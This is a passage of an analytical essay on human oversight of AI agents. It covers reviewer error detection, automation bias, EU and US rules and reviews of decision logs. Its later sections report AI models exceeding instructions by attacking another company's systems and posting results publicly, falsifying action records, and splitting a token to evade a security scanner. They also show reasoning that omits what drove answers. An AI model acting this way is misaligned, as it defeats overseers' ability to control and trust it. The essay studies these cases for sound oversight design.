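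Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 undetected errors for which the study has results, or 39 per cent. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so confidence was almost no help in identifying bad oversight. Time was a better indicator. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it. When they fixed the error, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the error rather than closer scrutiny.

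Participants readily dealt with errors that made the check fail, but they had to pass the check to hand in their work. They were also more vigilant after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden errors in the task immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

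Better displays don't necessarily help supervisors judge more accurately. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three user studies with an agent that operates a computer. An improved record of the agent's steps helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final judgements were no more accurate. Similarly, a clearer screen might lead nurses in a care home to approve decisions faster and more confidently without making their approvals any better.

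It may help more to change which actions reach the supervisor. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing work between a person and an agent, with 48 participants on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions under strategies that involved agreeing on a plan, but people's ability to intervene once such an action was visible did not improve as much. Participants' comments suggested that they intervened when they could recognise that their judgement was needed.

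Programmers already oversee agents partly in this way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 developers, found that they begin overseeing an agent before it acts, by configuring it to avoid mistakes they expect and revising its plan with it. For the care robot, a nurse could spend ten minutes before the round going through the list of residents and marking those whose refusals she wants to hear about tonight. She would still be weighing in advance, but she would have that day's facts.

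### Moral judgement is a different test

These experiments measure whether people detect errors. The researchers knew which command was dangerous and which program was faulty, so they could score every answer. Few experiments test how well supervisors weigh moral conflicts while a machine acts or waits, and the results on errors may not apply to those conflicts.

Moral mistakes could be harder to catch because nothing visibly fails. When the robot accepts a refusal, the resident is content, the round finishes on time, and the screen shows a decision that a reasonable person might have made. The nurse has to think of the reasons against it herself, which she is less likely to do once the robot has presented its answer. But nurses have strong views about how to treat patients, and may react to a robot that badgers a frightened man even if they would never notice a fault in its software. The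 high rejection rate for plans is weak evidence that people engage more when a choice concerns ends rather than means.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could ask experienced nurses to agree on cases in which accepting the refusal was clearly wrong, then mix those cases with many ordinary ones and show them all to other nurses. Half of these nurses would see the robot's choice first, and half would write down their own choice first. If the nurses who saw the robot's choice first wrongly accepted more refusals, the difference would measure how far automation bias affects their moral weighing. Where the experienced nurses disagreed, a supervisor's approval would count neither for nor against her.

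### Whether oversight wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the problem gets worse with use, and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who delegate a task to an agent get less practice at it, lose track of what the agent is doing and start to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that fluent work is correct. Developers may then treat these users' quick approvals as a sign of success and train the next version to get more of them, perhaps by writing smoother summaries.

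This position paper has stronger evidence for some of these steps than for others. It draws on long-established automation research, but some of the recent evidence is programmers' own accounts of becoming bored or distant from their code. The blog essay cites a 2026 analysis of over 11,000 reviews of agents' code, in which reviewers approved more and commented less as they gained experience, with approval rates rising by 14.5 percentage points. That looks like declining care, but the agents could also have improved, or reviewers could have learned when to trust them. Dissanayake and colleagues found no association between experience with such agents and the ability to catch hidden errors. Their sample was small and they didn't follow anyone over time, so the result only slightly weakens the argument.

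Mitchell and colleagues suggest many remedies, including breaks, rotation between tasks and regular practice without the machine. A nurse who still does one medicine round a week by hand would stay able to recognise a worrying refusal. She could also record her own decision before seeing the robot's, which would reduce its influence on her. The home could plant known mistakes among the robot's reports to see whether she finds them, as long as the mistakes concern invented residents. If she finds 8 out of 20, the best estimate of her detection rate is 40 per cent, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 64 per cent, so the home would need many more planted mistakes to compare one nurse with another. Such tests are also a form of workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results against her.

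Another remedy is to show the reviewer fewer requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats her attention as a limited resource in a mathematical model and finds that too many escalations can make a system less safe. Suppose, using figures from Anthropic's testers, that a reviewer catches 17 per cent of dangerous requests when she is fresh and 5 per cent when she is tired. If a filter removes enough harmless requests to keep her fresh, she will catch more in total as long as it passes on more than 5/17, or about 29 per cent, of the dangerous ones. Even a filter that misses most dangerous requests can therefore help, but only if the reviewer stays fresh. The model also covers an attacker who floods the reviewer with requests to hide the one that matters.

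Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, while an agent acts and requests authorisation for the next step. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants caught 28 per cent of hidden errors in the first three tasks and, after seeing their results, 51 per cent in the next three. Practice may account for some of the gain, but feedback takes little effort to provide and is worth trying.

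### What the EU's AI Act asks of a supervisor

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate, the supervisor must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for anomalies;
- interpret its output correctly;
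- remain aware of automation bias;
- disregard, override or reverse its output; and
- intervene or stop the system safely.

The article doesn't require a person to approve every act, so a nurse either in the loop or on the loop could satisfy it. For remote biometric identification, though, it generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

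These duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, a law that amended the Act, postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026, *Regulating AI Agents*). The earlier date covers uses that the Act lists, for example in education and the courts, and the later one covers products under EU safety law. A care robot that counted as high-risk because it was a medical device would probably fall under the later date. Gardhouse and colleagues add that many agents won't count as high-risk at all, and that the Act's oversight rules are ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

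In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier question the Act's provision on automation bias. The Act asks providers to enable awareness of the bias, but the causes of the bias include the system's design and the conditions in which people use it. The experiments support their doubt. Dissanayake and colleagues warned participants about the limits of the automatic check, and the participants still missed 61 per cent of the hidden errors. A nurse who understands automation bias may still have to judge 12 refusals while doing other work.

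In a 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions, the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's own privacy regulator, likewise warned against assuming that a person's presence makes a system safe. That person also needs the information and the power to change the outcome. An inspector can check for a stop button fairly easily, but to find out whether the nurse would press it when she should, he would need something like the planted mistakes that Mitchell and colleagues recommend.

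### Human judgement in the use of weapons

Weapons are the hardest case for continuous oversight, because the act is irreversible and the time to judge it may be very short. Mitchell and colleagues trace the phrase "human in the loop" partly to aviation, where the person's job is to prevent accidents, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the job is to authorise consequential actions. An officer who is not much good at preventing accidents can still authorise a strike, and her approval counts even if she had no realistic chance of noticing that the target was wrong.

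The 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require anyone to approve each strike. In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the US government explained that human judgement means involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and doesn't have to mean manual control. The directive also requires a weapon to keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator.

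Under this interpretation, a commander can do much of the weighing before she activates the weapon. The alternative is to require a person to judge each target. The better choice depends on how much time is available and what might change after activation.

Suppose a ship's defences detect a missile 14 kilometres away, travelling at 700 metres a second, which gives the crew 20 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together and an officer has to approve each interception, she has two seconds for each, enough to press a button but hardly enough to judge anything. The crew can decide in advance to intercept any incoming missile, since the target is an object rather than a person and few civilian things move like a missile. They still need some way to stop the system if it mistakes an airliner for a missile.

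Suppose a commander checks that there are no civilians in a valley, then sends a drone to look for tanks there for two hours. After an hour, a tank crew climb out with their hands up, and a family drives into the valley. The commander's limits on targets, area and time still hold, but the facts behind her decision have changed. An operator who must approve the strike can refuse it, provided that the camera shows the crew and the car and the operator doesn't simply trust the drone's label of "tank". The case for requiring approval for each strike is strongest here, because the facts have changed and the operator has time to look.

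The results with programmers may overstate how often trained officers would approve a wrong target, since officers know that people will die. But people are least attentive when a wrong proposal follows a long run of correct ones, and *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks. An army that relies on individual approvals would have to limit how many an officer gives in an hour, which would also limit how much speed it gained from the weapons.

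Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The current group of government experts had a mandate to work out elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in November 2026. Its 2025 draft referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and included limits on a weapon's targets, area, duration and scale. Like the US directive, that wording allows both kinds of judgement. The group decides by consensus, so a single government can block stricter wording.

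### What an imperfect supervisor is worth

Supporters of continuous oversight can accept nearly all of this evidence. A supervisor who stops 14 per cent of dangerous acts is better than none, and she costs little if the home already employs her. She may also have information that the machine lacks. The nurse remembers that a resident's wife died this morning, so she understands why he doesn't want to talk about his tablets, while the robot records an ordinary refusal. A supervisor who judges only from the robot's report loses most of this advantage and, like Anthropic's testers, will add little to a good automatic check.

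The power to stop is also worth more when a mistake repeats. Suppose the robot has a fault that makes it accept refusals it shouldn't, and the nurse has a 13.6 per cent chance of noticing each one. If her chances are independent, the probability that she notices at least one of the first ten is

1 − 0.864¹⁰ ≈ 0.77

or 77 per cent. She can then stop the robot and prevent the rest. At the 5 per cent rate of a tired reviewer, the figure is 40 per cent. Both are optimistic, because whatever hid the first mistake from her will probably hide the next ones too.

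The danger is that other people will count on the nurse for more than this. *Why Human Approval Often Degrades into a Rubber Stamp* summarises a 2022 study by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who examined 41 policies on human oversight of algorithms. According to that summary, weak oversight mainly produces compliance on paper and shifts the blame to whoever clicked "confirm". If the home skips a test of the robot because the nurse will be watching, it may lose more safety than she adds. Suppose the test would have found half of the robot's mistakes and she finds 14 per cent. The home would need both to stop 57 per cent, assuming each found mistakes independently of the other.

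The supervisor's power to stop the robot protects the residents who come after the mistake she notices. If she spots the fault at the fourth refusal, three residents have already gone without their tablets, and she won't know which three unless someone checks the log.

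## Reviewing decisions after the act

To identify those three residents, the staff need a record of what the robot did at each bedside. To judge its decisions, they also need a record of the facts it had, the options it compared and its reason for choosing one. Suppose the log contains only "20:14, room 12, refusal accepted". A nurse can work out that the man missed his heart tablet, but not whether the robot misidentified the drug, failed to recognise that he was confused, or tried to call her and failed.

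The reviewer also needs a standard to judge by. If the robot broke its instructions, a technician has to repair the fault, but if it followed a rule that nobody at the home would now defend, the staff have to change the rule. When judging whether a colleague did her job properly, the reviewer should apply the rule in force at the time, because it would be unfair to hold someone to a rule the home adopted afterwards.

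The reviewer needs time to read and the authority to get the robot's instructions changed, and the home needs a reliable way to change them. With the Andersons' system, the staff would enter the new case and derive the principle again. With a language model, they can reword its guidance or have the developer retrain it, but then they must test whether the change worked and what else it altered.

### A flight recorder for robots

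In 2017, Alan Winfield, whose group built the consequence engine, and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", the equivalent of an aircraft's flight recorder. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft open standard for robots that interact with people. They think it would be irresponsible to deploy such robots without a black box.

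The recorder stores sensor readings, motor commands, the positions the motors reached and the robot's decisions, ideally with the reasons for them. It stamps every record with the date and time. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder can't interfere with the robot's behaviour. A separate record names the manufacturer and gives contact details for the person responsible for the robot.

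When a recorder's memory is full, each new record overwrites the oldest. If the recorder had room for 400 records and wrote one for each of 120 daily offers of medicine, it would cover just over three days. Staff who read the log on Friday evening would find nothing from Monday.

The draft makes most of the useful contents optional. Each record of the robot's operation must include the time and a checksum (a number used to detect corrupted data), but the manufacturer may leave out the sensor readings, the decision and the reason for it. A robot could therefore comply without recording enough for anyone to judge its moral decisions. A care home should insist on those fields and add the rejected options and the version of the instructions in use, which have no dedicated fields in the draft. It should also ask residents whom they would allow to see the recordings, since the recorder can store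 sound and camera images from their bedrooms.

Winfield and colleagues published the draft as a request for comments and planned to provide free software with it. Their sample record describes a Nao, the small robot that the Andersons used. Event recorders for road vehicles are further ahead. The engineering body IEEE published a standard for them in 2004 and revised it in 2021. They help investigators reconstruct a crash, but a care home also has to reconstruct how its robot made a decision.

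### Correcting the case, the policy or the people

Staff can use a review to correct an individual case, change the policy behind it, or hold someone accountable. If the robot wrongly accepts a refusal at eight o'clock and a nurse reads the log at nine, she may still have time to offer the tablet again, so a prompt report is more useful to her than a detailed one. To change the policy, staff need many cases, because a rule that failed one unusual resident may suit everyone else. To hold someone accountable, they need evidence about people, such as who approved the rule and what the nurse saw on her screen.

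If the resident has died, nobody can correct his case, though the home still owes his family an explanation and perhaps amends. The staff can correct the policy, but only other residents will benefit. They can still hold someone accountable, no matter how much luck contributed to the death.

Harm that isn't physical can still be irreversible. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that was told to post its research results only on the company's internal chat but also posted them on a public site. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already read it and later used the method. The company could change its safeguards, but it couldn't make the result private again.

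Relying on review alone is therefore reasonable for mistakes about vitamins, which do little harm, but hard to defend for mistakes about sedatives. Delay does more harm when many robots share a policy. If a thousand homes use the same robot and it mishandles one refusal in 1,000, it will mishandle about 12 a day, or 84 before a weekly review.

### How many decisions to read

Nobody can read everything, so the staff have to decide how many records to sample. If a fault occurs in a proportion *p* of decisions, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions include no instance of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one, they need

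*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*)

For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 decisions, this gives 2,994.2, so reviewers must read 2,995 decisions. That is more than eight months of refusals in one home, and reading them at two minutes each would take about 100 hours.

Even then, the reviewer may read a faulty decision without recognising it. If she recognises 39 per cent of faults, the rate at which the programmers in Dissanayake's study fixed hidden errors, she has to read about 7,680 decisions for the same chance of finding one. She also learns little about how common a fault is from finding it once. If she finds one instance in 2,995 decisions, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 118,000 to one in 540.

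The required sample doesn't grow with the number of robots. A manufacturer that supplies a thousand homes could read three refusals from each, if the fault is equally common in every home. This is a strong argument for reviewing shared policies centrally, although the manufacturer's reviewers won't know the residents.

Staff can also read the riskiest cases first. Suppose the fault affects only heart medicine, which accounts for a tenth of refusals. The fault then occurs in one in 100 heart-medicine refusals, and reading 299 of them is enough. But if staff guess wrong and the fault affects only painkillers, they could read every heart-medicine refusal without finding it, so some of the sample should stay random.

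### Judging a decision by how it turned out

A busy home might read only the records of residents who later came to harm. Suppose that in a year the robot rightly accepts 4,000 refusals and wrongly accepts 100, and that harm follows 0.5 per cent of the right decisions and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The staff would read 25 records, 20 of which would show correct decisions, and would miss 95 of the robot's 100 mistakes.

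They might also misjudge the 25. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event, once it has happened, as easier to foresee than it was. After a resident collapses, the mumbled "no" in the log may look like an obvious warning. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate a decision as worse because it turned out badly, even if nobody could have known it would.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, tested outcome bias by repeating a 1988 experiment by Jonathan Baron and John Hershey. The 692 participants in the 2023 study considered the case of a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Either the man or his physician decided to go ahead. Each participant learned whether the operation had succeeded or failed, and rated the decision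 from −3 to 3.

The decision to operate was defensible whether the operation succeeded or failed. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, the patient could expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with it and 10 without. Yet participants who heard that the operation had succeeded rated the decision between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations higher than those who heard that it had failed. Even among participants who said that outcomes should not count, the difference was 0.64 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random participant from this group who heard of success would rate the decision higher than one who heard of failure about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the outcome had no effect.

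The participants were judging how good a medical decision was, and the evidence on moral judgements is less consistent. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* repeated an experiment in which outcomes had affected how ethical people thought a decision was, but its main preregistered analysis did not reproduce the effect. A care home therefore can't assume that its reviewers will show as much bias as Aiyer and colleagues measured, though they may still show some, since whether to accept a refusal is partly a medical question.

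A simple precaution is to show the reviewer the record only up to the decision and have her write down her judgement before she learns what happened. The staff should mix in cases that ended well, or she will guess that every resident whose case she reviews came to harm. The home could also ask her how she would have judged the decision if it had turned out the other way. In Baron and Hershey's original experiment, participants saw the same decision with both outcomes, and some said they gave it the same rating because they remembered their earlier answer.

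### Whether the recorded reasons are the real ones

If a robot follows explicit rules, the recorder can store the rule that determined its choice, and a technician can check the choice by applying the rule to the same facts. A language model instead writes a chain of thought, a line of reasoning that comes before its answer, but this text can leave out something that influenced the answer.

Researchers test for such omissions by planting a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the reasoning mentions it. Yanda Chen and colleagues did this in 2025 with six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent of the time.

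Young tested 12 models with public parameters on 498 multiple-choice questions, using the same six kinds of hint. The models mentioned an influential hint between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent of the time. When the hint was the user's own suggested answer, the average was 53.9 per cent. By keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. A home that stored only what the robot told the nurse would therefore lose the better evidence. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

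An experiment by Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, is closer to the care robot's situation. They gave 15 models questions along with evidence of the user's preferences, such as whether the user favoured utilitarian or duty-based ethics. The evidence appeared either in the user's message or in material from a software tool, such as a set of emails. It either stated the preference or left the model to infer it. Gema and colleagues then measured how often answers followed the preference (F) and how often the reasoning behind those answers recorded a decision to follow it (R). The share of all answers that followed it without such a record is

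F × (1 − R)

If half the answers follow the preference and 60 per cent of those record the decision, then 20 per cent of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference without recording the decision. For every model, this share was between 3 and 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came through a tool. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close the gap.

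A care robot would learn a lot about its staff this way. If the nurses' notes are full of complaints about needless calls, the robot might accept more refusals and record only that each resident seemed calm. A second AI model might not catch this. Gema and colleagues asked a model to look for answers that followed a preference. It ranked such a case above one that didn't about 71 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Letting it read the reasoning as well as the answer improved this by less than two percentage points.

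*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 models' reasons broadly matched their choices on moral dilemmas. But some models gave lofty reasons for choices that AI judges associated with a lower stage of moral development. This mismatch is weak evidence that the reasons were false, because the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg devised the stages to classify people's reasons, and someone can defend either side of a dilemma at any stage. A more practical worry for a reviewer is that the models reasoned in much the same style about very different dilemmas. If the reasons in every record are about the resident's dignity, she can't use them to tell one decision from another.

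Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a text can be incomplete without being false. When they allowed models more computation, mentions of the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings. They also found that a hint the text didn't mention could still affect the answer through the written reasoning. This is a good reason not to dismiss the text as irrelevant to the answer. But a reviewer can't learn from an accurate remark about the resident's calmness that the robot stopped calling because of the nurses' complaints.

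A model's written reasoning may be more reliable on hard questions. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task, and that models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A model may be able to decide on a routine refusal without writing out any reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends that people keep using such reasoning for communication and monitoring, but not treat it as an adequate explanation without further checks.

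The care home's most useful check is to rerun the recorded decision with one fact changed, as in the tests for consistency. Suppose the robot's recorded reason for accepting a refusal is that the resident was lucid. If it accepts the refusal in 48 of 50 runs with the original inputs and in 47 of 50 with the resident described as confused, his lucidity probably made little difference. This check requires the recorded inputs and access to the same version of the model, so the inputs may be more useful to a reviewer than the recorded reasons.

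### Two reviews from 2026

Reviewers can't always get that access. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then locked away the main model involved. This was a sensible precaution, but it prevented outside investigators from questioning the model. The investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a research group.

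According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. If they had divided the messages and files among themselves and done nothing but read them for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each one. They also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long.

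The investigators therefore had other AI agents do much of the reading. These agents were often unreliable, and some of their mistakes went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. METR couldn't rule out that the reviewing agents had deliberately misled it. A care home that asks one copy of a model to review another copy's refusals would face the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

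In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the record of some of their actions by making it look as if they had run a different command. The cases METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but a black box like the one Winfield and colleagues describe wouldn't necessarily have prevented them. Its one-way connection keeps the recorder from affecting the robot, but the robot can still send it false data. A better safeguard would be to compare the robot's record with an independent one, such as the pharmacy's count of unused tablets.

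METR and OpenAI agreed beforehand on seven questions for the review, mostly about what the agents did and why. The questions did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation should also look for the root cause. The review gave OpenAI and the public much better evidence about the incident, but it could not by itself establish which policy to correct or whom to hold accountable.

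OpenAI's July account of its long-running model describes a review that changed the policy. During limited internal use, the model bypassed restrictions in ways the company's earlier tests hadn't revealed. In one case it split up a password-like token so that a security scanner wouldn't recognise it. Each step could look acceptable by itself, so a reviewer who sampled single actions might have approved them all.

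OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures and trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the full series of actions in a task and can pause the work and alert the user. To check the changes, the company recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

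OpenAI was assessing its own remedy, and a test built from known failures can't show how the model will behave in a situation nobody has recorded. Still, this review led to a specific change that OpenAI could test. It also gave users more to do, because they have to examine the work and decide whether to let it continue each time the monitor pauses a session. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been trying to reduce needless interruptions without weakening the safeguards.

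## Joining instructions, escalation and review

OpenAI retrained its long-running model and added a monitor only after the model had misbehaved. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people who delegate work to an AI agent should combine instructions, escalation and review from the start. Its lead author, Kevin Baum, also helped design the agent that learned to rescue people from the water.

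Before the agent starts work, the person responsible for it writes a normative agenda. The agent then consults her only when the agenda requires it. Afterwards she examines what it did and revises the agenda. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, had already classed this as a form of on-the-loop oversight in which a person corrects a system by setting constraints before it operates.

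*Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) lists approval beforehand, review afterwards and escalation triggers as common patterns in working systems. Baum and colleagues want one document to connect them, so that a review can change the conditions for escalation and an escalation can expose a gap in the instructions.

### The secretary agent

Baum and colleagues' main example is an AI secretary for the head of a research group. It sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If she had to approve each of 30 items in an hour, she would make a decision every two minutes and would be doing her own correspondence again, with some help on the drafts. They conclude that approving every action defeats the purpose of delegating. They keep the option of approving a few important actions, to which this objection doesn't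 apply.

She could look at weekly totals instead. Suppose the agent receives 40 requests for meetings in a week and declines ten, each for a good reason, such as a slot already taken or a topic outside her main work. But students tend to ask at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled her diary. If 12 of the requests came from students and the agent declined eight of them, it turned down 67 per cent of the students' requests and 7 per cent of everyone else's. She might defend any one of those eight refusals, but not a pattern that shuts out her students.

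In another example, the agent sends an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen correspondents. Each has a reason to see it, but together they are a much wider audience than she would allow for confidential work.

Baum and colleagues argue that watching totals is too coarse to prevent such harms, because the pattern becomes visible only after the agent has produced it. They distinguish reasons that bear on a single action, such as a full diary, from plans and commitments that should guide many actions, such as looking after students. Similarly, a self-driving car can brake and merge perfectly but still fail its driver by putting speed ahead of the safe trip home she wanted.

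A human secretary would probably have noticed that the students mattered. The management writer Peter Drucker recommended that managers set goals and limits, leave subordinates to do the work and then assess the results. That works partly because subordinates absorb an organisation's values through training and conversation. Baum and colleagues don't think anyone can rely on an AI agent to do the same, so its supervisor has to write her commitments down. They may underestimate how much a language model's training already covers what professors owe their students, but it can't cover how this professor ranks students against journalists.

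### Four kinds of content and three phases

A normative agenda has four kinds of content:

- Purposes are what the agent should achieve, with an order of priority for when they conflict. The secretary should answer people promptly and keep the diary workable.
- Authorisation boundaries are the actions, data and people that the agent may deal with. It may decline requests from journalists but not send out manuscripts.
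- Considerations are the values and commitments that it should weigh when no rule settles a case, such as her duty to her students.
- Escalation triggers are the conditions under which it must hand a decision to her. They can include uncertainty, novelty, high stakes or a sign that its conduct is drifting over many actions.

In the specification phase, she writes the agenda and can try a draft on simulated correspondence. Her roles supply much of the content. As a supervisor she has duties to her students, and as an employee she has to follow her institution's policy on confidentiality. Roles can conflict, as when a student needs urgent help on the day her funder expects a report. The considerations behave like Horty's default rules. For example, the agent may decline an unexpected request from a journalist, but not if the journalist turns out to be an old collaborator.

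Suppose she leaves out mentoring because she has never had to put it into words. At run time, the agent declines the eight requests. In the inspection phase, she sorts the week's refusals by who was asking, sees the pattern, and realizes that she is committed to mentoring. She might then rank students above new media requests and require the agent to ask before it declines the same student twice. During inspection, she can also find cases where the agenda set no order of priority, and the students can object.

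Baum and colleagues call the process a spiral because each round should leave the agenda more precise. The rounds vary in length. The agent might flag one action during the day, and she might review its work each evening, examine longer-term patterns every few months and rewrite the agenda when her job changes.

But inspection also comes after the act, so the complaint about weekly totals applies to it too. By the time she sees the pattern, the agent has already turned the students away. Baum and colleagues can answer that her role as a supervisor should have prompted her to include mentoring from the start, and that a trigger for drift can interrupt a pattern she has foreseen. If she hasn't thought of a commitment, the agenda doesn't protect it in the first week, but it has the advantage that the agent should behave differently in the second.

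### A sample agenda for the medicine round

The care home could write its agenda on a single page. The right-hand column below contains what the staff add after a month.

| Content | First version | Added after a month |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Offer each resident the medicine that is due. Residents' safety comes before finishing on time. | Nothing |
| Authorisation boundaries | The robot may remind a resident twice. It may accept a refusal of any medicine on the doctor's low-risk list. It may not hide medicine in food or discuss it with visitors. | The robot may ask once why a resident is refusing. |
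| Considerations | A lucid resident's refusal counts heavily. Harm from a missed dose counts against accepting it. Repeated reminders count as pestering. | Several refusals of one medicine may mean that it is causing a problem. |
| Escalation triggers | Call a nurse if a resident seems confused or refuses a medicine that isn't on the list. If nobody answers within ten minutes, page the nurse upstairs. | Call a nurse at the third refusal of the same medicine in a calendar week, unless the resident has told a nurse that he wants to stop taking it. |

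During that month, a woman refuses her evening painkiller on 18 days out of 30. She is lucid and the painkiller is on the low-risk list, so the robot accepts every refusal. A nurse sorts the log by resident, notices the repeated refusals and goes to see her. The tablets make the woman dizzy, but without them walking hurts so much that she has stopped coming down to lunch. The robot followed the agenda all 18 times, but the staff hadn't considered that repeated refusals of a low-risk medicine could cause harm.

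The new trigger takes some of the nurse's time. If each resident takes a different medicine on each of the four daily rounds and refuses one offer in ten at random, the chance of three or more refusals of the same medicine in a week is about 2.6 per cent. With 120 medicines, that produces about three calls a week by chance, which seems acceptable for finding the woman with the painkillers.

The home would also have to decide who may revise the page. Baum and colleagues limit their account to one person in charge, but here a doctor, a manager and several nurses would share the agenda and might disagree about it.

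### What the system has to make possible

The robot needs some mechanism that makes it follow the agenda. Developers can train it to respond to the agenda, build limits into its decision process, or impose limits from outside, such as through a monitor that stops the robot and calls a person. Baum and colleagues set three requirements for whatever combination the home uses.

Articulability means that the system can represent the agenda as reasons that may outweigh each other. Suppose a technician reduces the first version to a list of drugs whose refusal the robot may accept. The robot might behave correctly for months, but nobody could tell from the list that painkillers are on it because missing one dose does little harm. Without that reason, staff are less likely to realise that missing 18 doses is different.

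Inspectability means that people can compare a whole series of actions with the agenda. The system must include tools for finding patterns, because a log with a sound justification for every decision isn't enough if nobody can read it all or group the entries. Whoever designs these tools influences which patterns people find. If the secretary agent's report grouped refusals by time of day, the professor might never notice that students were being refused.

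Modifiability means staff can change a single consideration and have the change reach the robot promptly and reliably. If every revision required months of retraining, staff at the next monthly review would still be examining decisions the robot had made under the old agenda.

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that could meet these demands. Like the bridge agent, it uses default rules to limit what an underlying AI agent may choose, and a guard blocks anything else. In the paper's example, an AI therapy assistant has one rule to protect private data and a higher-ranked rule to follow the patient's expressed wishes. When a patient writes that he is going to the park to hurt himself, the assistant protects his location and does nothing. A human adviser objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of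 harm. The system then adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above privacy, without changing the underlying agent.

The patient then sends the same message but asks the assistant not to intervene. The new rule supports reporting the risk, the rule about wishes supports leaving him alone, and nobody has ranked one above the other. The system permits both, so the underlying agent decides, perhaps by considering its therapeutic goal or the chance of a successful intervention. This leaves a decision about a man's life to the part of the system that Jahn and colleagues had separated from moral reasoning, though they see it as a good use of the agent's flexibility. An escalation trigger for unranked conflicts would send the case to a person, and the agenda could require the assistant to report the risk if nobody answered in time.

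### Where the scheme can fail

Baum and colleagues name four kinds of failure, each of which could leave a resident without the nurse he needs:

- In a specification failure, the people in charge write an incomplete or unsuitable agenda. The staff forgot about repeated refusals.
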